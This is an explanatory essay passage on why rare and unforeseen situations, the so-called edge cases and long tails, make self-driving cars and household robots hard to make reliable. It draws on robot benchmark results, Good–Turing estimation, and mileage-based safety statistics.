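"Go on green unless something prevents it" is a similar default for a car. It is short and nearly always right, but McCarthy points out that a conclusion drawn from such a default is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. The software therefore still has to detect whatever might prevent the car from going. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire truck that was crossing on red with its siren and lights on.

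The qualification problem concerns written rules, which a trained network doesn't have. A network that imitates human drivers may learn the default and many of its exceptions from recordings of their driving, without anyone writing them down. But the recordings, like a written list, can lack an exception that the car later encounters.

Lehman and colleagues make this argument about training data. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes, from uncertainty, where they cannot. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (Sunstein, 2024) applies Knight's idea of uncertainty to outcomes that people can imagine but cannot assign probabilities to. Lehman and colleagues use it more broadly for "unknown unknowns", outcomes that nobody has thought of.

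Lehman and colleagues challenge the assumption, behind most machine learning, that situations on the road come from the same distribution as the training data. If they do, and there are enough examples, a low average error in training predicts a low average error on the road. The prediction can fail if the road's distribution changes. Recordings of traffic from 2015, for instance, contain no shared electric scooters because companies had not yet put them on the streets, so more data from that year would not have prepared a car for them. Lehman and colleagues argue that billions of people keep inventing things, so the distribution keeps changing in ways that developers cannot foresee.

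A network still gives an answer when it is shown something new. Lehman and colleagues imagine one that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. If an unknown species falls on the edible side of the boundary, the network will recommend eating it, whereas a sensible person would leave it alone. A separate detector could flag the mushroom as unfamiliar, but the system would still have to choose what to do next. Not eating the mushroom is safe, but a car in moving traffic has no option that is safe in every situation.

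The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, arguing that people can be treated as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues reply that a caveman could not have estimated when somebody would invent the graphics chip. Friedman's view is of some practical use here, since a company can count how often its cars encounter something new and so estimate the probability of a surprise in general. But the software can't use that estimate to work out how to respond to any particular surprise.

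Lehman and colleagues accept that the failures of current models keep changing and that training larger models on more data has been very powerful. Their argument shows that low error on the training distribution does not guarantee correct behavior outside it. Experiments are needed to find out how well a particular network copes there, perhaps with help from a vision-language model.

### Avoiding things without recognizing them

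The strongest objection to all this is that a car can avoid hitting something without knowing what it is. Lidar measures where solid surfaces are, whether they belong to a person in a dinosaur costume, a sofa or a papier-mâché planet. The software only has to keep the car out of occupied space and leave it enough room to stop.

For unfamiliar appearances, the objection is largely right. A car only needs to keep well clear of a sofa on the road. A costumed child requires more caution because the child may run, but a car can slow down near anything that moves and is about the size of a person. Lidar would measure the kangaroo's distance without any assumptions about its feet. The robotaxi behind the articulated bus would have stopped if its software had treated everything the sensors detected as solid, and the car in Tempe could have stopped for an unidentified object moving across the road.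 Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew in 2026 that general-purpose vision software does "a pretty good job" with oddities such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. He considers situations harder when they require reasoning about human behavior.

In those situations there may be nothing to hit. When an officer raises a hand, a car must not enter the road ahead, even if it is empty. A closed lane is often empty too. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

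On September 20, 2026, a driverless Waymo car drove through a farmers market in Denver while vendors were setting up, injuring nobody. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo vehicle drove through the South Pearl Street Farmers Market* gives two versions of how it got in. The organizers said it drove around the barricades. A local television station reported that someone had moved the barricades for vendors and that the car followed a vendor's vehicle past a "Road Closed" sign. If the second version is right, the car was following another vehicle, which is usually good evidence that a road is open, but this road was closed.

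Surfaces can mislead in the same way. Koopman and Widen mention a vehicle that drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete, which can look like flat, empty road. On a flooded street, cameras and lidar may detect the surface of the water but not its depth. A driver can guess the depth from the curbs or from how other cars are getting through, but only after recognizing that it is water.

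Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle, with what looked like a clear gap between them. He slowed down because something seemed wrong. Then he noticed the dog was standing on its hind legs, and realized it was straining against a cable leash he could not see. A car that avoided only the objects it had detected might have driven through the gap and dragged the dog down the road. The clue was the dog's posture, which an obstacle detector does not measure.

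A car that avoids everything also brakes for harmless objects, such as a plastic bag blowing across the road, and hard braking in traffic can cause a rear-end collision. Let p be the probability that the object is a person, H the harm of hitting a person and B the harm of braking hard for nothing. Braking is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, or when p is greater than B/(B + H). If hitting a person is a thousand times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever p is above about 0.1 percent. It should therefore drive through a bag only if the software is at least 99.9 percent sure that the object is not a person, and if that confidence is justified.

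## Why homes are open-ended for household robots

Most of a household robot's work consists of touching things, so it can't deal with an unfamiliar object by keeping away from it, as a car often can. To load a dishwasher, it has to grip a glass firmly enough to hold it without breaking it, and it has to identify which glasses the owner washes by hand.

A home also has less structure than a road. Drivers in one city follow the same markings, signs and traffic law, and a company can map the streets once for its whole fleet. Each kitchen needs its own map, which goes out of date whenever someone puts the scissors in a different drawer. Household objects are also harder to describe than vehicles. A few numbers give a car's position and speed, but a crumpled towel can take an enormous range of shapes. A depth sensor may measure the table behind a clear glass instead of the glass. A saucepan may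 hide a spoon, and suds may hide a knife. Children and pets get in the robot's way and move things while it is working.

Homes are easier than roads in one respect, because a household robot moves slowly, and if it stops when it is unsure, the usual result is an unfinished chore. Stopping is not safe if the robot is tilting a pan of hot oil, holding a blade near someone's hand or helping a person out of a chair. A two-legged robot also needs working controls to stay upright. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera in December 2025, apparently because its remote operator had disconnected. For most chores, though, edge cases limit a home robot's usefulness more than its safety, since a robot that stops at every unfamiliar object is harmless but doesn't clear the table.

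### Clearing a table

Suppose the owner says "clear the table" after dinner. The robot has to decide which objects the instruction covers and where each one goes. It then has to pick them up, carry them without spilling or dropping anything, put them down, and judge when the job is finished.

Many current robots do this with a vision-language-action model, which is a vision-language model trained further to produce robot movements. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model first uses the camera images and the instruction to produce the next small job in words, such as "pick up the plate". It then generates the arm, gripper and wheel movements for that job and repeats the process with new images.

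A robot clearing the table can put plates in the sink and used napkins in the bin. If a glass is still full, the robot could carry it level, empty it first or leave it where it is, and the right choice depends on whether the person drinking from it has gone to bed or only to answer the door. Neither rule covers a medicine bottle. If the robot puts it in a low cupboard, a toddler may find it, and if it puts the bottle anywhere out of sight, someone may forget a dose. A child's drawing with a gravy stain looks like waste paper, but the parents may want to keep it.

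The instruction is the same each time, and the robot could identify every object correctly and still do the wrong thing. It doesn't know this household, and recordings from other homes can't supply that knowledge. The robot could ask about anything unusual and leave it on the table until someone answers, which would cover all three cases without a list. But it would have to notice that the drawing is unusual, when most stained paper on a dinner table is waste.

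An explicit instruction can help. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a later Physical Intelligence model would follow an instruction that contradicted its training. In the training data, clearing a table always meant putting trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate dish bin. The researchers asked for the reverse. Earlier models tended to repeat the pattern in the training data, while π0.7 followed the instruction much more often. An owner who says "keep any drawings" therefore has a fair chance that the robot will keep them. But the owner has to think beforehand of drawings and everything else the family would miss, which is the difficulty McCarthy described with his rowboat.

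### Tests in unfamiliar homes

Variety in the training data helps robots cope with new places. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that the number of different environments and objects mattered far more than the total number of demonstrations. Black and colleagues doubted that this would be enough for long chores such as cleaning a kitchen, because nobody could record enough of the plausible situations. They used about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in homes, but 97.6 percent of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, such as other kinds of robot and captioned images from the web.

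The robots then worked in three real homes that were not in the training data. The tasks included putting dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials of each. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so getting half the dishes into the sink earned about 50 percent. The robots made consistent progress in all three homes, on tasks that often took two to five minutes.

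To test how the number of training homes affected performance, the team trained separate versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version saw the same number of distinct samples, so adding locations increased only the variety of the data. In mock homes that were new to the robots, average performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control model trained on the test homes.

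This result is evidence against the need to list edge cases. If every new kitchen contained many edge cases that only data from that kitchen could fix, the control model should have been clearly better. But data from the hundred or so homes was not enough alone. Performance fell sharply when the team left out the other data, even for a model trained directly on the test homes. Much of what the robots needed in a particular kitchen therefore came from recordings and images unrelated to it.

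New objects were harder than new rooms. As the number of locations grew, success with familiar kinds of object improved faster than success with unfamiliar kinds. Black and colleagues also report persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, a spill hidden behind the robot's own arm, and a robot that repeatedly opened and closed a drawer while putting things away. Ten trials per task are too few to reveal rare failures, since even ten successes in a row would be compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four.

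By April 2026, Physical Intelligence had tested π0.7 in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions in sequence, and it did so far more reliably with π0.7 than with π0.5. Across all the experiments, Ai and colleagues report success rates that were often above 90 percent for tasks in the training data, and 60 to 80 percent for tasks that were new or new to a particular robot. Unfamiliarity therefore still lowers success considerably, though much less than it would if the model could only repeat what was in its training data.

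The team also retrained the model without the fifth of the robot data that had the most varied tasks. It did much worse on new tasks than a model retrained without a random fifth. Developers can thus prepare a robot for some situations they never thought of by collecting varied data, which differs from working through a list of known failures.

In another experiment, the robot had to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the team had recorded no robot data. It could not do the whole job from a single instruction, but it could when a person talked it through steps such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used such coaching to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, and in tests on five new tasks the robot did about as well alone as with a coach. Ai and colleagues caution that they can't be sure which tasks are new, because a data set this large may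 contain similar actions under another label. This uncertainty complicates the argument for both sides, since whether something is an edge case depends on what the data cover.

Figure, another robotics company, ran a larger test in unfamiliar homes in 2026. Its humanoid robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the company collected no data in those homes and did not adjust the model between them. The robots completed 56 percent of the trials, compared with 9 percent for a similar model that had not first trained on Figure's recordings of human behavior. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* explains that the homes and objects were new to the robots, but they had practiced the chores elsewhere.

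Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. If making a bed takes ten steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the robot finishes the bed with probability p¹⁰. A 56 percent success rate then corresponds to about 94 percent per step. To finish 99 percent of beds, the robot would need to get each step right 99.9 percent of the time. A low score on a long task can therefore result from small, ordinary errors, even when nothing unusual happens.

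Developers still expect to adapt general models to particular jobs. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets companies upload data from their own robots and fine-tune the latest model on it. The company claims only that a better general model needs less of this data.

### A hundred chores in simulation

Thousands of trials in real homes would be slow and expensive, so researchers also compare robots in simulation. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), a simulated two-armed robot attempts 100 household tasks in seven scenes. Entrants receive 20,000 recordings, about 1,950 hours, of people doing the tasks by remote control. The tests use the same tasks, but objects may start in different places. A robot fully succeeds only if it meets every condition of the goal, but a measure called the Q-score gives partial credit.

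Robot Learning Collective, an independent team, won the 2025 competition, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. The team came ninth in 2026 with the system described in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026). He, Ye and colleagues took second place with the system described in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026). *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from a group that includes Shanghai Jiao Tong University, presents another system.

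| System | Tasks | Test cases | Full success | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective, 2025 | 50 | hidden | 12.4% | 0.260 |
| Larchenko and colleagues, 2026 | 100 | public | 27.3% | 0.446 |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | 100 | hidden | 41.2% | 0.615 |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, 2026 | 100 | public | 45.4% | 0.641 |

The best of these full-success rates is more than three times the previous year's winning rate. The added tasks don't explain the improvement, because on the 50 tasks common to both years, the Q-score of Larchenko and colleagues' learned model rose from 0.260 to 0.371, even with less time allowed for each attempt. Each of the four systems still left its task incomplete in more than half of its attempts.

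Many of those failures have little to do with unlisted situations. Larchenko and colleagues reviewed ten tasks from both years and labeled the causes of failure. Poor dexterity, mostly inaccurate grasping and placing, accounted for about 30 failed episodes each year. The robot had 200 recordings of each task to learn from, so a clumsy grasp of an ordinary object is hardly an edge case. Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge* reports that the tasks with no successes in 2025 usually had one tricky step, sometimes one that human operators also found difficult.

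Other failures support the argument better. People in the recordings do a task in a particular order, and a robot that skips a step can end up in a situation they never faced, such as standing at a closed refrigerator with both hands full. The score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero in 2026. In seven of the ten test cases, the tray of bacon was on a lower refrigerator shelf, about 41 centimeters lower than in every training recording. A person would hardly notice the difference. But the robot failed in the other three cases too, so the lower shelf was probably only part of the cause.

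The same model sometimes handled situations that weren't in its recordings. It picked up a beetroot it had dropped and carried on, although the team had given it no examples of recovering from a mistake. It attempted such recoveries more often than the 2025 version, which had trained on half as many tasks.

Real robots still do not recover reliably from failures. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes a robot making pour-over coffee and reports how well it recovered at two steps in handling the filter. After a failure at one step, the robot succeeded in only 14 of 100 further tries. With an added component that took account of its recent movements, it succeeded in 94. For the other step, the figure rose from 8 to 82. Targeted repairs can therefore work very well for a known failure, but someone first had to identify these two steps as points of failure.

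A general-purpose model can also take over difficult tasks. Larchenko and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control of the robot for 14 tasks on which their own learned model was weak. GPT-6 Astra first studied human recordings, practiced each task in simulation, and kept notes on what worked. In the tests it averaged a Q-score of 0.639, against 0.108 for the learned model. When the researchers moved practice sessions to unfamiliar layouts, 8 of 17 first attempts succeeded. But a typical test episode cost tens of dollars and took about 17 times longer than real time. The simulation also paused while the model computed its next action, whereas in a real kitchen food would keep cooking.

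The BEHAVIOR tasks don't test the problem of the child's drawing. Each task has a fixed goal that the simulator can check, so the robot never has to work out whether the family would want an exception.

### Remote workers in customers' homes

In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid home robot, with the first US deliveries planned for 2026. NEO is meant to do basic chores on its own, but for an unfamiliar task the owner can book a session with a 1X employee, who sees through the robot's cameras and controls its body with a virtual-reality headset. 1X uses these sessions to train its model. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the Chinese company Unitree also tells customers that most tasks will need remote operation at first.

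1X also limits what its NEO robot may do. Smartmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the company initially blocks all cooking, which keeps the robot away from hot oil and boiling water. This restriction works like a narrow operational design domain for a car.

Remote workers can supply judgment that the robot lacks, but a booked session helps only if the owner knows in advance that a task will be unfamiliar to the robot. An owner who leaves NEO to clear the table, a chore it has done many times, won't have booked an expert in case there is a drawing under the plates. The robot would have to recognize the problem itself and then wait for help.

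The Wall Street Journal spent a day testing 1X's NEO robot at the company's headquarters in October 2025. SlashGear reports that a human operator controlled everything, so NEO completed no tasks on its own. Smartmania reports that in an early press test, also under remote control, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Because a person was making the decisions, unfamiliar situations can't be the main reason NEO was slow and nearly fell. Its body and controls also limited it.

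1X has since improved NEO's hardware with new hands that can sense touch and control their force, but the robot still needs reliable autonomy for everyday chores (Vargas, 2026, *Home robots can already walk*). According to SlashGear, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, expected NEO to do most tasks by itself later in 2026, though not very well at first.

An owner would also care about reliability over weeks, which separate trials in unfamiliar homes don't measure. Suppose a robot clears the table three times a day and gets everything right 99 percent of the time, far above the 56 percent in Figure's trials. Over four weeks, it would still have about a 57 percent chance of at least one mistake. The harm would depend on the mistake. Someone can clear a forgotten plate in a few seconds, but may not notice that the robot threw out a medicine bottle until the next dose is due.

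## How individually rare events add up

Whether a company can ignore the situations missing from its list depends on how many kinds there are and how rare each kind is. Ten thousand kinds of failure that each occur once in 10 billion miles cause as many failures as ten kinds that each occur once in 10 million miles, but the ten thousand are much harder to find.

### Light and heavy tails

The table describes two imaginary driving systems whose failures range from fairly common to extremely rare.

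| Each kind occurs once per | Light tail: number of kinds | Light tail: failures per million miles | Heavy tail: number of kinds | Heavy tail: failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million miles | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 million miles | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 billion miles | 10 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 billion miles | 10 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 1 |

The light-tailed system has ten kinds of failure at every level of rarity, so the rarest add almost nothing to the total. The heavy-tailed system has ten times as many kinds at each step down the table, which exactly offsets their rarity, so every level adds the same number of failures. Fixing the ten most common kinds would remove 90 percent of failures in the light-tailed system but only 25 percent in the heavy-tailed one.

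Now suppose each system drives a billion miles and engineers then fix every kind of failure that occurred. The light-tailed system is left with about 0.005 failures per million miles. The heavy-tailed system's rate falls only from 4 to about 1.3, because the engineers will have seen just 63 percent of the kinds that occur once per billion miles and about 10 percent of the rarest kinds. A second billion miles and another round of repairs would lower the rate to about 0.95, and each further improvement would take many more miles.

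Koopman's rule of thumb in *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* is that the most common 10 percent of edge cases cause 90 percent of the problems. If so, fixing those cases would make failures ten times rarer. That would be a good result for a system that only helps a human driver recover from mistakes. But a driverless car has nobody to handle the remaining failures, and Koopman thinks it needs to be right far more often.

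### Koopman's two fleets

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two fleets that each meet one unsafe surprise per million miles. Each fleet drives a billion test miles, which Koopman equates to about 25 round trips on every road in the world, and meets about a thousand surprises.

One fleet faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring on average once per 100 million miles. In a billion-mile test, engineers see each kind about ten times, and the chance of missing at least one kind is about 0.5 percent. With luck, they can fix them all.

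The other fleet faces 100,000 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles. Only about 1 percent of them, or roughly 1,000 kinds, appear in a billion miles of testing. If engineers repair all of those perfectly, about 99,000 kinds remain, and the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million miles to about 1.01 million.

Koopman chose the numbers in this comparison to show what could happen. A slide labels the real world a heavy-tail distribution, but with a question mark. The second fleet's surprises don't strictly form a tail, since they are all equally rare. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the shape of the distribution is not essential and that people use "long-tail challenge" loosely. They attribute the difficulty to dangerous events being rare and to the great many variables that can combine to cause them.

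Koopman's result also depends on each repair fixing only one kind of surprise. If every repair also fixed 999 related kinds, the 100,000 kinds would behave like 100 groups, each turning up once per 100 million miles, and the second fleet would be in the same position as the first. The heavy-tail argument therefore depends on work on known cases not carrying over to unknown ones.

### Estimating what has not turned up yet

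A company doesn't know how many kinds of surprise exist, so it can't tell directly which of the two fleets it has. It can estimate this from its own log with the Good–Turing rule, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If the log contains n events, and f kinds of event appear in it exactly once, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about f/n.

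If any given event in the log had happened last, it would have been new to the company only if no other event in the log was of the same kind. This is true of a share f/n of the events. The next event should resemble one picked at random from the log, so the chance that it will be new is about f/n.

Suppose a company has logged 200 surprises, and 50 of them are of kinds it has seen only once. The chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is then about 25 percent. If the fleet meets one surprise per million miles, it meets a new kind about every 4 million miles. Even if engineers fix everything in the log, the fleet will still meet an unsafe surprise about that often, unless some of the repairs also work for kinds they haven't seen.

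According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the expected squared error of the estimate after n surprises is at most about 0.61/n. After 200 surprises, the typical error is therefore at most 5.5 percentage points. The estimates for Koopman's two fleets would differ by far more than that. After a thousand surprises, the first fleet would have almost no kinds seen just once, so its estimate would be near zero. The second would have about 990, so its estimate would be 99 percent.

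The estimated share of rare events depends on which events count as the same kind. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied recordings from wearable motion sensors. When they sorted the recordings only by activity, two people's data fell into 14 categories. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement raised the number to 78. With still finer categories, about 95 percent of the data belonged to categories with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, but a high figure is expected with so few admissions and so many possible codes. If engineers described every driving surprise in full detail, each would be unique and the estimate would always be 100 percent. For repairs, it makes sense to count two surprises as the same kind if fixing one also fixes the other.

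Repairs also complicate the count. Once engineers have fixed a kind of surprise, it stops causing trouble and may stay in the log as a single event, which makes the tail look heavier than it is. To avoid this, the company would have to keep counting the situation whenever it comes up again, even though the car now handles it.

Pal and colleagues' method also assumes that events are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. It therefore can't use a log from Phoenix to predict how often a car will meet something new in a snowy city or after traffic has changed. A software update can also introduce failures that the old version never had.

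### How many miles would show that a car is safe

A company can measure its vehicles' total failure rate without knowing anything about the kinds of failure. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many miles of driving this takes.

Let F be the failure rate, meaning the chance of a failure in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ, or about e^(−Fn) when F is small. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below F, a company must drive enough miles without a failure that a car with rate F would have only a 5 percent chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 0.05 gives Fn ≈ 3, so the company needs about 3/F failure-free miles.

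American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to give good evidence that its death rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate its death rate to within 20 percent, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died. At the human rate, that would be 8.8 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars about 400 years.

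Fleets have grown much larger since then. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At over 4 million miles a week, it will have passed 275 million in early July. But the calculation assumes that one unchanging car drives all those miles without a death. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) objects that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience, and that the rate for human drivers varies with many factors.

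If only the current software counted and Waymo updated it weekly, each version would have about 4 million miles behind it. A week without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 75 per 100 million miles, nearly 70 times the human rate. Counting only the current version is too strict, since successive versions presumably have much in common and earlier miles remain some evidence about later ones. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* defends calculations that assume nothing changes as a check on overconfidence, because evidence that is too thin under that assumption is certainly too thin in practice. The same contributor mentions that aviation has this problem too. Supporting a claim of less than one accident per billion flight hours would take about 3 billion hours without an accident, and the flying done before certification adds almost nothing to the case.

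A fleet is safe if its total rate of serious crashes is low, however many kinds of failure cause them. Koopman's second fleet would be acceptable if its 100,000 kinds of failure together caused one serious crash per billion miles. The number of kinds becomes a problem when the total rate is too high and the company is relying on fixing failures to lower it.

### Rare events in training and simulation

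Rarity also makes learning harder, a problem Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. Each adjustment in training uses an average over a batch of examples. If one recorded moment in a million shows a near miss and each batch has 1,000 examples, about 999 batches in 1,000 contain no near miss. In the remaining batch, the useful signal from one example is averaged with random variation from 999 others.

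Liu and Feng proved a theorem about this noise. Let ρ be the share of examples that carry information about dangerous events. They compare the ordinary batch average with one that counts only the contributions of those examples. Under their assumptions, both give the right value on average, but the ordinary one has at least 1/ρ times the variance, which is a factor of a million here. Liu and Feng call this exponential growth because they measure rarity by the number of zeros in 1/ρ. Making an event ten times rarer adds one zero and multiplies the variance by ten.

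The theorem assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing, on average, to the adjustment. This is a reasonable approximation in Liu and Feng's work on testing, where a network learns how surrounding vehicles could endanger the car. It is less plausible for learning to drive, because thousands of examples of ordinary braking probably teach something about emergency braking. Liu and Feng say that the assumption mainly simplifies the analysis and that the effect persists if the assumption is roughly true.

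One remedy is to train only on dangerous events, but someone has to find them first. Liu and Feng (2022) explain that crash recordings alone would not be enough, because the network also needs near misses, in which the car avoided a crash, to learn from success as well as failure. Many moments in a crash recording are also useless for training because nothing dangerous has happened yet. As a car gets safer, it produces fewer examples of the failures that remain.

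Testers can make rare events common in simulation. If a pedestrian runs out from behind a truck once in a million crossings, a tester would need 100 million simulated crossings to see it 100 times. With importance sampling, the tester makes it happen in one crossing out of ten and gives each occurrence a weight of 1/100,000 in the final estimate, so seeing it 100 times takes only about a thousand crossings.

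These weights become unstable in complicated scenes. If a scene has thirty variables and the tester's change to each one doubles or halves the weight, weights can range from about one billionth to one billion. A single simulated run could then determine the whole estimate. Liu and Feng report that existing methods are therefore mostly limited to short scenes with few moving objects.

More fundamentally, reweighting cannot produce an event that nobody has put into the simulator. Koopman and colleagues argued in 2019 that simulation can replace test drives through known rare events but doesn't reduce the miles needed to observe which rare events occur. Simulation does let a company gather many of those miles with human-driven cars.

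Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026), in *Dash2Sim*, turned ordinary dashcam videos into simulated scenes. They recovered 4,244 scenes of roadworks from 17 US cities, while the datasets from company and research fleets that they list cover one to six cities each. They then tested five planning programs trained on ordinary driving on the 2,201 scenes that passed an automatic check. The programs received the exact positions of all objects, so they didn't have to recognize anything. The best still scored only about 60 out of 100, and all of them had trouble with the lane changes that roadworks require. Dashcams could make rare scenes much cheaper to find, but only scenes that a camera has recorded.

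### An insurer and a hundred subsystems

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* that fixing problems as they come up does not work at all for a long tail. He imagines a fire insurer with revenue of $2.5 million a month. It pays a claim of around N million dollars about every N^1.5 months, which means a claim of around $5 million about once a year and one of around $25 million about once a decade. After each big fire, the insurer finds a way to prevent that sort of fire. Within a few decades it has eliminated 95 percent of fires, but Wentworth calculates that its expected profit is still negative infinity, because most of the expected loss always came from the worst fires.

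The frequencies he gives don't support that result if they refer to claims of at least N million dollars. Claims then average a finite amount, about $3 million a month, and fires above $25 million account for only $0.6 million of that. An insurer that prevented all the smaller fires would make a profit. For the average to be infinite, huge claims have to be more common, for example if claims of at least N million dollars occur every √N months.

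Commenters on the post also objected that losses have a ceiling. Even if every insured building burned down, the total loss might be $10 billion, and under Wentworth's formula a loss that large would occur about once in 83,000 years. Wentworth agreed that most real long-tail problems come from the combined frequency of many rare events, each with limited consequences, rather than from the size of any one event.

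Wentworth gives the example of a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a new kind of problem. He counts 100⁶, or a trillion, places where something can go wrong. If 30 percent of problems come from such interactions, engineers could spend millions of hours on repairs without noticeably reducing the total. His count treats the same six subsystems in a different order as a new case. Counting each group of six only once leaves about 1.2 billion, which is still far too many to repair one at a time.

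One commenter replied that a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely. If each of the 1.2 billion interactions causes a failure once in 10¹⁵ miles, the car fails about once per million miles. If each causes one once in 10¹⁸ miles, the same number of interactions makes the car fail only about once per billion miles. Wentworth's 30 percent is also an assumption. In the conventional software that NIST researchers studied, most failures needed only one or two conditions. The commenter cited a real failure in which software mistook a woman holding a bicycle for one riding it, which doesn't need six subsystems. Wentworth answered that engineers with problems like that haven't really started on the long tail yet.

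Another commenter proposed that value depends on a threshold. A product might win 1 percent of its potential market with a failure rate of 0.1 percent, half of it at 0.01 percent and nearly all of it at 0.001 percent. Repairs don't have to eliminate every rare failure if they bring the rate below the level customers or regulators require. Large technology companies make a lot of money from software full of bugs. Wentworth accepted the threshold idea and said it put the point better than he had, but he added that those companies would not survive if one bug in a hundred killed somebody.

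The threshold reply is the more damaging one, because it replaces Wentworth's "cannot" with the question of whether repairs can bring the failure rate down to a target. For the heavy-tailed system in the table, a billion miles of driving and repairs would meet a target of 2 failures per million miles, but not a target of 1. For Koopman's second fleet, the same driving and repairs would not meet either target if the fleet's failure rate started above that target.

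### Whether driving has a heavy tail

There is little evidence on this. To measure the tail of rare events, a company would have to publish how often its cars fail in ways it hasn't seen before, and public crash data don't record that. In 2020, Koopman proposed such a measure, which counts new surprises in perception and planning separately. He added that a million miles without a surprise would show only that looking for more had become expensive, since the remaining ones could still be too frequent for safety. Even basic crash rates are hard to calculate for most companies because the US requires them to disclose crashes but not how many miles their cars drive, as Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

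Waymo publishes its mileage and sorts its crashes into 11 types. Of about 180 crashes with a reported injury through June 2026, 88 were rear-end collisions, regardless of who was at fault. These types describe how vehicles collided but not why, so having almost half of the injury crashes in one familiar type doesn't show that the causes have a light tail. For example, a car could be in a rear-end collision after braking for a plastic bag or for a dinosaur costume.

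The totals are more informative, because they include the effects of every unlisted situation that Waymo's cars have met. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death in those 271.3 million miles, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance on similar streets. Even allowing for chance, the true rate is probably below one per 35 million miles. Rare situations, however many there are, have not pushed serious crashes above the human level in the places where Waymo operates and with the human help its cars receive. There isn't enough data yet to tell whether this is also true of deaths, which are much rarer.

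Many of the failures reported in the news also involve common situations, such as roadworks, which Ghosh and colleagues call a persistent failure mode for commercial systems in 2026. These failures aren't evidence for a heavy tail, though they fit Koopman's later definition of an edge case, which doesn't require rarity.

### Halloween, storms and larger fleets

The calculations so far treat failures as independent, like separate rolls of a die. The cars in a fleet, however, may all run the same software and so share the same weakness, and many of them can meet the same trigger at once. As examples of such triggers, Koopman and colleagues list holidays with costumes, such as Halloween and Mardi Gras, along with floods, blizzards, wildfires, clock changes and coordinated cyberattacks.

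Suppose cars misread costumes once per 100,000 miles on Halloween and never on other days. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would have about six such failures on October 31. Averaged over the year, that is one per 36 million miles, which looks rare. If the failures were spread evenly, they would come about nine weeks apart and engineers might repair the fault after the first, but all six happen on the same day.

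Clusters also weaken the evidence from large mileages. After five years on the road, a company has seen only five Halloweens, however many cars it owns, and may not have seen a major earthquake. Remote staff who can easily handle scattered requests for help also may not keep up when hundreds of cars run into trouble at once, as in San Francisco's power cut of December 2025.

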